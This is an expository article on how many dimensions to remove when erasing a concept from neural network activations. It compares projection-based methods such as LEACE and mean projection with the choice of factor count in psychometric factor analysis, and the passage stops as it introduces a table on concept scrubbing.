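# Choosing how many dimensions to remove when editing a concept out of a network

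## Removing a concept by projection, and two ways to get the rank wrong

Concept erasure methods edit the internal activity of a neural network so that it no longer carries information about a chosen concept, such as a person's gender, the tense of a verb or the truth of a statement. Most of these methods delete some dimensions from the vectors of numbers the network computes, and whoever makes the edit has to decide how many. Deleting too few leaves the concept readable, while deleting too many also removes unrelated information. Psychologists make a similar decision when they choose how many underlying factors to extract from a set of test scores, and they have spent decades studying mistakes in that choice.

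### Activations, directions and subspaces

For each input, each layer of a network produces a list of d numbers, called the layer's activation, where d is the layer's width. An activation is a point in a space with d axes, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space. The component of an activation x along a direction u, written uᵀx, is how far x extends in that direction. We compute it by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

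Concepts often line up with directions. In the classic example from word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same direction separates masculine words from their feminine counterparts. But the pattern doesn't always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

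Some concepts need more than one direction. Several independent directions span a subspace, so two span a plane and three span a three-dimensional space. Lee and colleagues note that some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which requires a plane. Truth may require one too. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, whose work is the starting point of *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), found that classifiers trained to spot true affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 16 models have separate directions for "is true" and "is false" that are not opposites. Two directions estimated from noisy data will almost never line up exactly, so the fact that they span a plane proves little. The effective rank is more informative because it falls towards 1 as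 the two directions align. It was 1.93 for the better of the two classifiers.

Under the superposition hypothesis, summarised in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Removing one direction then shortens any other that is not at right angles to it. If the cosine between two directions is 0.6, removing the first leaves the second at 0.8 of its length.

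### The edit

Take k directions, each of length one and each at right angles to the others, and make them the columns of a matrix U with d rows. The basic edit is

x′ = (I − UUᵀ)x,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The product Uᵀx gives the k components of x along the chosen directions, multiplying by U rebuilds the part of x that lies in their subspace, and the subtraction takes that part away. The number k is the rank of the edit: how many independent dimensions it removes. (Some papers count the other way. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) the rank r is the number of dimensions preserved, so the edit removes d − r.)

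Suppose a layer of width three encodes the tense of a verb in its first two coordinates, and in its third whether the subject is plural (n = 1) or singular (n = −1). Let u₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and u₃ = (0, 0, 1). A past-tense verb with a plural subject has the activation (3, 4, 1). Its component along u₁ is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so a rank-one edit subtracts 5u₁ = (3, 4, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 1). The same arithmetic for every tense and rank gives:

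| Tense | Before the edit | Rank 1: remove u₁ | Rank 2: remove u₁, u₂ | Rank 3: remove u₁, u₂, u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | (3, 4, n) | (0, 0, n) | (0, 0, n) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Present | (−4, 3, n) | (−4, 3, n) | (0, 0, n) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Future | (1, −7, n) | (4, −3, n) | (0, 0, n) | (0, 0, 0) |

Removing one dimension leaves the three tenses at different points. Removing two makes them coincide and preserves the distinction between singular and plural. Removing three destroys that distinction too.

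### Probes and guardedness

To check whether activations encode a concept, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. A probe that scored verbs by their component along u₁ would work well before the edit, giving 5 for past, 0 for present and −5 for future. After the rank-one edit, it would give every verb 0, even though the activations still encode tense along u₂. Researchers can detect the remaining tense information only by refitting the probe, which means training a new one on the edited activations.

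A concept is linearly guarded when no linear probe predicts it better than a guess that ignores the activations. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defines this by accuracy, requiring that no linear classifier beat a rule based only on how common each label is. *LEACE* (2023) uses a stricter definition, requiring that no linear predictor achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss function. The paper proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

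The rank-two edit above meets the stricter standard if plural subjects are equally common in all three tenses. If they were more common in the past tense, the class means would also differ in the third coordinate, and a guarding edit would have to remove part of the singular–plural distinction. This makes correlated concepts hard to separate at any rank.

In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) insist on stating which strength of guardedness is meant. If one fitted classifier fails to recover the concept, that is evidence about that classifier and that sample. If every linear classifier fails, that is a stronger property, and full statistical independence between activations and concept is stronger still. The difference can be large. After Ravfogel and colleagues edited word vectors to remove gender, a linear classifier's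 accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy.

The guarding rank and the stopping count are also easy to confuse. The guarding rank is the smallest rank of any edit that meets a stated standard of guardedness. In the tense example, it is two. The stopping count is the number of rounds an iterative method runs before its stopping rule is met. One such method is iterative nullspace projection, which deletes a probe's directions, refits the probe and repeats. Jin and colleagues define the two quantities separately because they can differ.

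Incomplete removal means that someone can still recover the concept after the edit, as at rank one in the table. Collateral damage means that the edit removes information or abilities unrelated to the concept, as at rank three. A badly chosen subspace can cause both at once, so a clean edit requires a well-chosen subspace as well as the right rank.

### What the edits are for

Fairness is the oldest of the main uses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen job candidates and found that realistic details, such as a company's name and culture, brought out differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race or gender. They then neutralised one direction for race and one for gender at each layer by setting the component along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. This typically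 brought the differences under 1%. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than 0.5% for two of the model families and by 1 to 3.7% for a third. Setting the component to zero, as the basic formula does, also removes the variation along the direction, but it had left some models unable to give valid answers.

Collateral damage is a particular risk for this use, because sensitive attributes are correlated with legitimate information. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that screens CVs. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so an edit that removes gender may also make it harder to predict a person's profession.

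A second use is to test whether a network relies on a concept. Ordinary probing shows only that the information is present. Causal probing, as *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the term, manipulates the information and measures how the network's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%.

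A drop like that could come just from deleting many dimensions. To check this, Elazar and colleagues used a random-subspace control, removing the same number of randomly chosen directions, and accuracy fell only to 89.7%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the work in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Removing 41 random directions left word prediction at 94.0% and removing 240 left it at 90.2%, but removing 779 cut it to 4.7%. BERT's layers here are 768 wide, so removing 779 random directions leaves essentially nothing, and we can learn little about any particular concept from an experiment at that rank.

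Developers also want to remove knowledge, for instance of dangerous or copyrighted material. They usually edit the network's weights to make the removal permanent. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, subtracted concept-related directions from a model's word embeddings and projected others out of its weight matrices, for 18 concepts including Harry Potter. Their full method worked well at removing concepts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on four-option questions about the erased concept fell from 84.4% to 29.1%, where chance is 25%, and retraining on a few relevant paragraphs raised it only to 35%, compared with 70% or more for earlier methods. But the method also did fairly serious damage to related knowledge, as accuracy on neighbouring topics, such as other fantasy novels, fell from 92.4% to 76.4%.

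### The psychologist's version of the problem

The Personal Values Questionnaire, which Jessor and Jessor gave to 432 Colorado high school students from 1969, has 30 items. Students rated from 0 to 9 how strongly they liked, for example, having the grades to go to college, getting along with other young people, or deciding how to spend their own free time. The items were meant to reflect the values of academic achievement, social love and independence. Nobody can observe these values directly, but if they exist, students who rate one achievement item highly, for example, should tend to rate the others highly too.

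Factor analysis looks for such patterns. A factor is an unobserved variable that the analyst assumes in order to explain why several measured variables vary together. Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, write the common factor model as

x = Λξ + δ.

For the questionnaire, x holds one student's 30 answers (as deviations from the average), ξ holds the student's standing on m factors, and δ holds whatever is specific to each item. The matrix Λ has 30 rows and m columns. Its entries are the loadings, each giving the strength of the relation between one item and one factor; some studies use the word "saturation" instead. The model implies that the covariances among the items are

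Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ,

where Φ contains the variances and covariances of the factors, Λ′ is Λ with rows and columns exchanged, and Ψ contains the item-specific variances. Ψ is diagonal, so everything that two different items share has to come through the factors. If two achievement items load 0.8 and 0.7 on a factor with variance 1, and on nothing else, their covariance is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the second item belonged instead to an independence factor that correlates 0.3 with achievement, the covariance would be 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168.

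The data do not determine Λ uniquely, so an analyst can rotate the factors to make them easier to interpret without changing the fit. Similarly, rotating the columns of U within their subspace leaves UUᵀ and therefore the edit unchanged. In both cases, the analyst has to choose the number of dimensions on other grounds.

Overextraction means extracting more factors than the data-generating model contains, and underextraction means extracting fewer. A retention rule is a procedure for deciding how many to keep. The designers' intention does not settle that number. Preacher and colleagues fitted models with two to ten factors to the answers of 212 of the students. They also doubt that real data have a true number of factors, and recommend choosing the number that best serves a stated goal. On that view, overextraction and underextraction have an exact meaning only in simulations, where the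 researcher sets the number of factors.

### The two decisions side by side

| | Factor analysis | Concept erasure |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst counts | Unobserved variables behind the measured ones (m) | Independent dimensions to remove from the activations (k) |
| What the count is based on | Variance that the measured variables share | Labels saying which inputs have the concept |
| What happens to the result | The factors are kept | The concept's dimensions are deleted |

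Someone editing a network deletes k dimensions and keeps using the rest, whereas a psychologist keeps the m factors. Researchers have proposed three ways to choose k: the fewest directions possible, enough that no probe can detect the concept, or a number set by the purpose of the edit.

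## What happens in factor analysis when too many or too few factors are extracted

Psychologists can measure the effect of extracting the wrong number of factors by simulating data for which they know the right number. They write down a loading matrix with, say, three factors, use it to generate answers for a few hundred imaginary people, and have a program extract two or five factors from those answers. They then compare the output with the original matrix. In most of these simulations, a missing factor does more harm than an extra one. The reasons matter more here than the result, because only some of them apply to editing a network.

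### What a wrong count does to people's scores

Fava (1990), in *The Misspecification of Components and Factors*, simulated tests with different loadings (0.4, 0.6 or 0.8), sample sizes (75, 150, 225 or 450 people) and numbers of variables per factor (4, 6 or 12). The square of a loading is the share of a variable's variance that the factor explains, so the factors explained 16% of each variable's variance at the lowest loading and 64% at the highest.

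Fava analysed the data with two methods. Maximum likelihood factor analysis fits the common factor model by finding the loadings that make the observed data most probable. Principal component analysis finds weighted sums of the variables, called components, that capture as much variance as possible. It has no counterpart to Ψ, the term for item-specific variance, so a component can absorb variance that belongs to one item alone. Both methods can produce scores that estimate where each person stands on each factor or component. Fava judged a solution with the wrong number of factors or components by how closely its scores matched those from the correct solution.

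Extracting too many factors made the solutions worse overall, but with loadings of 0.6 or 0.8, the solutions lost little information even with the largest number of extra factors Fava tried. Extracting too few factors seriously degraded the solutions even when only one was missing, and each additional missing factor made them worse.

Strong loadings did the most to keep solutions stable under overextraction, while large samples and many variables per factor helped less. No condition consistently kept solutions stable under underextraction. This suggests that the two mistakes produce different kinds of error. Overextraction mainly fits chance patterns, which matter less when the real patterns are strong or the sample is large. Underextraction fits a model with too few factors for the data, and a larger sample doesn't correct that.

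Fava and Wayne Velicer, the dissertation's adviser, published a paper on overextraction in 1992 and one on underextraction in 1996. They concluded that overextraction usually does little harm, with an important exception when loadings are weak and samples are small. Two variables that each load 0.4 on the same factor correlate at only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In a sample of 75 people, chance typically shifts a correlation of that size by about 0.11, so unrelated variables can easily look as closely connected as related ones. With loadings of 0.8, the correlation is 0.64 and the typical error is about 0.07. When loadings are weak, a surplus factor can therefore fit chance correlations nearly as large as the real ones, and variables can load on it instead of on the real factors.

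In the 1992 paper, scores from factor analysis and component analysis still correlated at 0.97 with nine surplus factors, as de Winter and Dodou (2016) report in *Common Factor Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis*. This correlation measures how similar the two methods' scores were when both extracted too many factors, not how close either came to the correct scores. Within each method, the surplus factors did make the scores worse. When Fava extracted too few factors, even the similarity between the methods was low.

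The default retention rule in most statistical packages typically keeps about one component for every three variables, according to a passage from Fava and Velicer quoted in *Comparison of three computational procedures for solving the number of factors problem* (Piccone, 2009). On a 36-item test with three factors, that rule would keep about 12 components, nine too many.

### How factors merge and split

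Suppose eight school tests measure two abilities, verbal (V) and mathematical (M), which correlate at 0.5. Each test loads 0.8 on the ability it measures and 0 on the other. Two tests of the same ability then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and two tests of different abilities correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The table shows invented results from extracting one factor or three.

| Test | True loadings (V, M) | One factor | Three factors, the third fitting noise (V, M, N) | Three factors, with M split (V, M₁, M₂) |
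|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8, 0 | 0.68 | 0.8, 0, 0.1 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Reading | 0.8, 0 | 0.68 | 0.8, 0, −0.1 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Spelling | 0.8, 0 | 0.68 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Grammar | 0.8, 0 | 0.68 | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Arithmetic | 0, 0.8 | 0.68 | 0, 0.8, −0.1 | 0, 0.8, 0 |
| Algebra | 0, 0.8 | 0.68 | 0, 0.8, 0.1 | 0, 0.8, 0 |
| Geometry | 0, 0.8 | 0.68 | 0, 0.8, 0 | 0, 0, 0.8 |
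| Probability | 0, 0.8 | 0.68 | 0, 0.8, −0.1 | 0, 0, 0.8 |

With one factor, the program can at best reproduce the average of the 28 correlations between tests, which is 0.457, so it gives every test a loading of √0.457 ≈ 0.68. The fitted correlation is too low for two tests of the same ability and too high for two tests of different abilities. The single factor merges the two abilities, so a student who is strong in languages and weak in mathematics gets the same score as a student with the opposite profile.

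If the correlations are exactly 0.64 and 0.32, two factors reproduce all of them and a third adds nothing. Real samples are noisy, so the third factor usually picks up small, scattered loadings like those in the fourth column. Extracting a third factor can also split a real one. Suppose that, by chance, arithmetic and algebra each correlate at 0.58 with geometry and probability, instead of 0.64. The program can fit this with two mathematical factors, M₁ and M₂, that correlate at 0.9, since 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58. The verbal factor is unaffected, and adding the scores on M₁ and M₂ roughly recovers the original mathematical score. But an analyst who interprets M₁ and M₂ as separate abilities will report an ability that doesn't exist.

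In *Effects of under- and overextraction on principal axis factor analysis*, Wood, Tataryn and Gorsuch (1996) studied what happens when too few or too many factors are extracted using principal axis factoring with varimax rotation, a very common pair of procedures. Principal axis factoring estimates how much variance each variable shares with the others, extracts factors from the shared part, and repeats until the estimates settle. Varimax then rotates the factors, keeping them at right angles, until each has some large loadings and many near zero. According to Piccone's summary, underextraction put much more error into the estimated loadings than overextraction did, but overextraction followed by varimax could split factors and create false ones at the expense of true ones. If the data have only one real factor, its variance can spread over one or two false factors.

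Louis Thurstone and Raymond Cattell, two pioneers of factor analysis, both considered overextraction the less serious mistake. Piccone thinks later evidence undermines this a little, because splitting can obscure the true structure enough to invalidate a psychological interpretation. An analyst who needs accurate loadings for the main factors can tolerate a surplus factor fairly well, but one developing a questionnaire cannot, because they have to decide how many traits it measures. Fabrigar, Wegener and colleagues (1999) also prefer too many factors to too few, arguing that the major factors remain well estimated and the surplus ones are poorly defined. They recommend at least three or four variables for each factor.

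Splitting also affects concept erasure, but in a different form. An editor who removes a subspace doesn't need to name the directions in it, so there is no risk of inventing a trait. But if noise splits one concept direction into two that have a cosine of 0.9, removing both deletes the concept direction and a second direction, at right angles to it, that arose only from noise. Anything else the network encodes along that second direction is also lost.

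The finding that overextraction is the milder mistake carries over much less well to editing a network. A psychologist can ignore a surplus factor, since it is just an extra column in a table, but cannot separate two merged factors using the merged score. For an edit, it is closer to the reverse. If the rank is too low, the rest of the concept stays in the activations, where a refitted probe may find it and a further edit can remove it. The information deleted when the rank is too high is no longer available to later layers. The finding is therefore not a good argument for removing a few extra dimensions to be safe.

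### How far the estimated loadings drift

Lawrence and Hancock (1999), in *Conditions affecting integrity of a factor solution under varying degrees of overextraction*, measured how extracting too many factors affects the loadings rather than the scores. They varied the sample size, the loading size, the extraction method, and the numbers of variables, factors and surplus factors. They compared each solution with the true loadings, measuring bias and variability separately for loadings that should be zero and those that shouldn't. They then calculated how fast each measure changed as the number of surplus factors grew. The nonzero loadings generally degraded as overextraction increased, more so in component analysis than in factor analysis.

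The missing Ψ probably explains this difference. In data that fit the common factor model exactly, a surplus factor has no shared variance left to explain, but a surplus component can nearly always explain some of the variance unique to each item. De Winter and Dodou's simulations with samples of 50,000, where chance hardly matters, fit this explanation. In one simulation, three factors correlated at 0.5 and the loadings alternated between 0.8 and 0.4. When two surplus factors were extracted, the loadings from factor analysis still correlated above 0.99 with the true ones. With two surplus components, the loadings from component analysis correlated with the true ones at 0.952, down from 0.980 with the right number of components.

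A projection edit resembles component analysis in this respect because its formula has no separate term to protect variance unrelated to the concept. Removing a surplus direction therefore does some damage even with unlimited data, unless the activations don't vary along it.

De Winter and Dodou also compared extracting too many factors with extracting too few under one design. Their baseline had 18 variables, three uncorrelated factors and loadings of 0.6. They generated 10,000 samples for each condition and analysed them with principal axis factoring and component analysis, usually with varimax rotation. The table gives the average correlation between estimated and true loadings in samples of 50 people.

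| Factors extracted (true number: 3) | Factor analysis | Component analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.835 | 0.805 |
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.871 |
| 3 | 0.914 | 0.924 |
| 4 | 0.903 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.891 | 0.875 |

In factor analysis, extracting one factor too few did more harm than extracting two too many (0.040 against 0.023). In component analysis, the difference was much smaller (0.053 against 0.049).

The conditions in these comparisons differ in more than the number of factors extracted. Where factors were missing, de Winter and Dodou made the omitted factors weaker than the retained ones. With two factors extracted, for example, the loadings were 0.7 and 0.5 on the retained factors and 0.3 on the omitted one. That makes underextraction look milder than it would with three equally strong factors. The average also covers only the retained factors, so losing a factor altogether doesn't count against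 the solution. But unequal factors are harder to recover however many are extracted. With loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and all three factors extracted, factor analysis scored only 0.873, about the same as with one factor missing. The table supports the usual ranking of the two mistakes, but I wouldn't rely on the size of the gap.

Larger samples show that the harm from extracting too few factors depends heavily on how strong the missing factor is and whether it is correlated with the others. With 50,000 people, factor analysis recovered the retained factors almost perfectly (above 0.99) in all three of the reported conditions with missing factors. The factors in these conditions were uncorrelated and unequal in strength, so the program could find the strongest and leave out the weak ones without mixing them. De Winter and Dodou also tried extracting one factor when there were three equally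 strong factors correlated at 0.5. The correlation with the true loadings fell to about 0.23, so low that they left the condition out of their analysis. Merging the three factors would produce almost exactly this result, since a single factor that loads in the same way on all three groups of variables correlates at about 0.22 with each true factor.

The studies disagree about which method is less affected by extracting too few factors. Fava found that maximum likelihood factor analysis degraded more than component analysis, but in de Winter and Dodou's small samples, component analysis did slightly worse. The results may conflict because Fava's within-method comparisons measured each method's solutions with too few factors against its own solutions with the correct number, while de Winter and Dodou compared both methods with the true loadings.

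Factor analysis sometimes warns of overextraction by returning an improper solution, in which the factors supposedly explain more than 100% of a variable's variance. Some researchers treat this as a sign that the model is wrong. In the samples of 50, it happened in 9.0% of runs with one surplus factor and 25.7% with two, but in under 2% of runs with missing factors. With maximum likelihood estimation, the rate reached 86% to 89% in three of the overextraction conditions. De Winter and Dodou discarded the runs with improper solutions, which could have made overextraction look better than it is, but component analysis did about equally well on the discarded samples (0.878) and the retained ones (0.875). Projection gives no such warning, because the formula for the edit produces a valid activation at every rank up to d, including the rank at which nothing is left.

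### How realistic the simulations are

Velicer's group mostly simulated very tidy tests, with nearly equal loadings, uncorrelated factors and many variables for each factor. Critics objected that this design favoured some of the conclusions. Snook and Gorsuch pointed out in 1989 that an earlier study by the group had used 36 variables, so it was no surprise that factor analysis and component analysis agreed. A formula from Keith Widaman, which de Winter and Dodou reproduce, makes the objection precise. If every variable loads on one factor, all loadings equal l, each factor has v variables and there is no sampling error, then

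component loading = √(l² + (1 − l²)/v).

For a true loading of 0.6, component analysis gives 0.76 with three variables per factor, 0.68 with six and 0.64 with twelve. The overestimate comes from item-specific variance that leaks into the component, and it shrinks as variables are added. Fava's tests had at least four variables per factor, so they don't cover the cases where component analysis and factor analysis differ most.

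All of these tests are small compared with a neural network. De Winter and Dodou used between 9 and 36 variables, whereas a BERT layer has 768 dimensions. Network researchers can often generate many more examples than psychologists can recruit people, which should reduce sampling error. But a probe also has far more directions in which to find a chance pattern, so results from samples of 75 or 450 people don't show how many activations to collect.

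Van der Eijk and Rose (2015), in *Risky Business*, simulated survey items that all measured a single dimension and found that factor analysis was poor at recognising this. They limit their conclusion to one-dimensional data because nobody can be certain of the structure underlying real surveys. They also criticise many simulations with several dimensions for using few data sets, which leaves it unclear how typical the results are. Preacher and colleagues go further and doubt that real data have a true number of factors at all (see the previous section).

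If real data contain many small influences, whether a factor is surplus is a matter of degree. In one condition, De Winter and Dodou simulated such influences by adding 200 minor factors that together explained 20% of the variance. Even with 50,000 people and three factors extracted, the loadings from factor analysis correlated with the true loadings at 0.959, the method's only result below 0.99 among the 20 reported conditions. De Winter and Dodou didn't test overextraction with the minor factors present, when a fourth factor might have picked up one of these real influences instead of noise. That combination is probably the closest match to a network, where a surplus direction is likely to overlap with several other concepts if the superposition hypothesis is right.

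## The case for removing the fewest directions possible

If an extra direction probably overlaps with other concepts, an editor has good reason to remove as few directions as possible. Supporters of the smallest edit argue that theory determines the right rank, so nobody needs to search for it, and that removing any more dimensions is a needless loss. For a concept with K classes, removing K − 1 dimensions is always enough for linear guardedness, and a short calculation gives the exact minimum.

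### Why K classes need at most K − 1 dimensions

Suppose each activation x belongs to one of K classes, and let μⱼ be the mean activation of class j. A linear probe computes Ax + b, so its average output in class j is Aμⱼ + b. If all the class means are equal, this average is the same for every class. The output can still vary between inputs, but if the loss is convex, replacing the outputs in each class with their average doesn't increase the expected loss (Jensen's inequality). A constant prediction is therefore at least as good as any linear probe.

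Conversely, if no linear probe beats the best constant predictor, the class means must be equal. The constant predictor's weights are all zero. At that point, the slope of the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers, with respect to the weights for class j is pⱼ(μ − μⱼ). If this is nonzero for any class, a small change in the weights lowers the loss, so a linear probe beats the constant. *LEACE* uses this argument to prove that linear guardedness and equal class means are the same condition.

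To count dimensions, it helps to restate the condition in terms of covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. Write the label as K numbers, with a 1 for the input's class and 0 elsewhere. The covariances between the d coordinates of x and these K numbers form the cross-covariance matrix C, which has d rows and K columns. Column j is

cⱼ = pⱼ(μⱼ − μ),

so C is zero exactly when the class means are equal. An edit of the form x′ = Px + q, called an affine edit, changes C to PC. It guards the concept if and only if PC = 0, meaning that P sends every column of C to zero.

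The columns of C sum to zero because μ is the weighted average of the class means, so at most K − 1 of them are independent. Projecting out the subspace they span makes PC zero, so removing K − 1 dimensions is enough. For the lower bound, let r be the rank of C, the number of independent columns. A guarding edit has to subtract the whole of every vector in an r-dimensional subspace, which an edit of rank below r can't do. The guarding rank for affine edits is therefore exactly r.

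In the earlier example with three tenses, the class means were (3, 4, 0), (−4, 3, 0) and (1, −7, 0) when plural subjects were equally common in each tense. If the tenses are equally common too, the columns of C are a third of these vectors. They add up to zero and the first two aren't parallel, so C has rank two, and the edit has to remove the plane containing the three means. If the means had been (3, 4, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (−3, −4, 0), they would have lain on a line, and removing one dimension would have been enough.

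Correlation with another concept tilts the plane without necessarily adding a dimension. Suppose 80% of past-tense verbs have plural subjects, against 50% in the present and 20% in the future. The third coordinates of the means become 0.6, 0 and −0.6, but the columns still add up to zero, so the rank is still two. The edit leaves only the component along the direction at right angles to the tilted plane, roughly (−0.07, −0.10, 0.99):

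| Tense | Plural subject | Singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.40 | −1.59 |
| Present | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Future | 1.59 | −0.40 |

Each row averages zero when weighted by how common plural subjects are, so the edit preserves tense. A threshold at zero still separates plural from singular.

In the common factor model, the number of factors m is also the rank of a covariance matrix, Σ − Ψ, if no factor is redundant. But chance correlations in a sample usually obscure that rank, so psychologists need rules for how many factors to retain. Sampling error can't push the rank of C above K − 1, because its columns add up to zero in every sample. If a concept has two classes with different means, C therefore has rank one, and there is no need to choose how many directions to remove. With more classes, sampling error can still raise the rank. If three true means lie on a line, their estimates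 will almost certainly form a thin triangle, and the estimated rank will be two.

### Mean projection and spectral attribute removal

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced mean projection, the simplest method that follows from this result. For two classes, mean projection removes each activation's component along the difference between the class means, so that the two means become equal. For K classes, it uses K − 1 such differences.

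On GloVe word vectors, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling masculine from feminine words to 50.6%, while iterative nullspace projection needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. With gender-neutral words as a third class, mean projection used two directions to reduce accuracy to 34%, while the iterative method took 12 rounds to reach 35%.

The extra rounds might still remove subtler traces of gender, but most of the improvement they brought came from reducing the number of dimensions. Running 35 rounds raised the agreement between the word vectors and human judgements of similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, whereas mean projection alone raised it only to 0.385. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection by removing 34 random directions, which have no particular connection to gender, the agreement averaged 0.478. This is good evidence for making the smallest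 edit, at least for gender in these vectors.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) presents spectral attribute removal, which handles any number of classes at once. A singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix finds the direction in activation space that covaries most with the labels, then the next strongest at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction's singular value measures how strongly it covaries with the labels. The method deletes the first k directions, where k can't exceed the rank of the matrix. Shao and colleagues choose the smallest k for which the first singular value is more than a set multiple of the largest one left in place. If k equals the full rank, PC = 0 and the edit guards the concept. For two classes, the result is the same as mean projection.

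Their own test on gender seems to contradict this. Removing one direction from GloVe vectors didn't affect the linear classifier's accuracy, and removing two reduced it to 50.2%. This is probably because the calculation didn't subtract the overall mean first. Suppose two equally common classes have means (10, 1) and (10, −1). With the overall mean subtracted, C has rank one and its only direction is (0, 1), which separates the classes. Without that step, C has rank two and its strongest direction is (1, 0), along which both classes have the same mean. Removing that direction leaves the classes as separable as before, so a second direction has to be removed to erase the concept.

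### LEACE and the oblique projection

Every affine edit that guards a concept has to send the columns of C to zero, but it can put the edited activations in different places. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses this freedom to keep them as close as possible to the originals. Its formula is

x′ = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ).

The matrix W whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions with no correlations. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace that WC spans, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For two classes whose means differ by δ, and activations with an invertible covariance matrix S, this simplifies to

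x′ = x − δ · [δᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀS⁻¹δ].

The edit moves each activation only along δ, but how far it moves depends on other coordinates that correlate with the activation's position along δ. The edit is therefore an oblique projection, which moves points at a slant to the subspace they end up in, unlike an orthogonal projection, which moves them at right angles to it.

*LEACE* gives an example with two coordinates. The first, x₁, and the label z are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The second coordinate is x₂ = x₁ + z. Only x₂ covaries with the label, so an orthogonal edit sets it to zero. But x₁ still predicts part of x₂, and LEACE replaces x₂ with that prediction:

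| Label z | Before | Orthogonal edit | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits have rank one and erase the label completely. The average squared distance from the original points is 2 for the orthogonal edit and 1 for LEACE.

The minimum-distortion guarantee generalises this comparison. Among all affine edits that make the cross-covariance zero, LEACE has the smallest expected squared distance from the original activations. The same edit is optimal under every measure of distance that comes from an inner product, so there is no need to decide which coordinates matter most. However, the guarantee covers only distance, so the edit could still make unrelated concepts unreadable or noticeably change the network's output.

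LEACE also doesn't preserve more information than an orthogonal edit that deletes the same subspace. In the table, a linear map turns either edited version into the other, so a newly fitted linear probe without regularisation could do equally well on both. LEACE moves activations a shorter distance, which matters for the later layers because their weights suit the original activations. But its oblique projection can also lengthen activations, and at some layers of some models, repeated LEACE edits made them grow until the computation failed. The developers fixed this by mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection, which works because any weighted average of two guarding matrices also guards the concept.

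Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs. One common form deletes the component along the difference between the mean activations with and without a concept. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE when the activations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix. Whitening then changes nothing, and the two-class formula above becomes an ordinary orthogonal projection. Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. This form of steering still removes the mean difference in that case, but it generally moves the activations further than necessary.

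### What the early LEACE experiments found

One of the first experiments with LEACE, in 2023, used short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After a rank-one edit to BERT's last layer, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. A classifier trained on the edited activations to predict profession was 77.3% accurate, compared with 79.3% before the edit. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

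Refitting the profession classifier raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem because equal class means ensure that any linear predictor has the same average output for men and women overall, while the gap compares men and women within the same profession.

The methods differ more in how many dimensions they remove when a concept has many classes. For 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 of the 768 dimensions in a BERT layer. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

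Low rank also makes it practical to edit every layer of a model, which the LEACE paper calls concept scrubbing. The table shows how removing part of speech from the layers affected four of the seven models tested. The figures are in bits per byte of text, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. The last column shows a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency and ignores the context.

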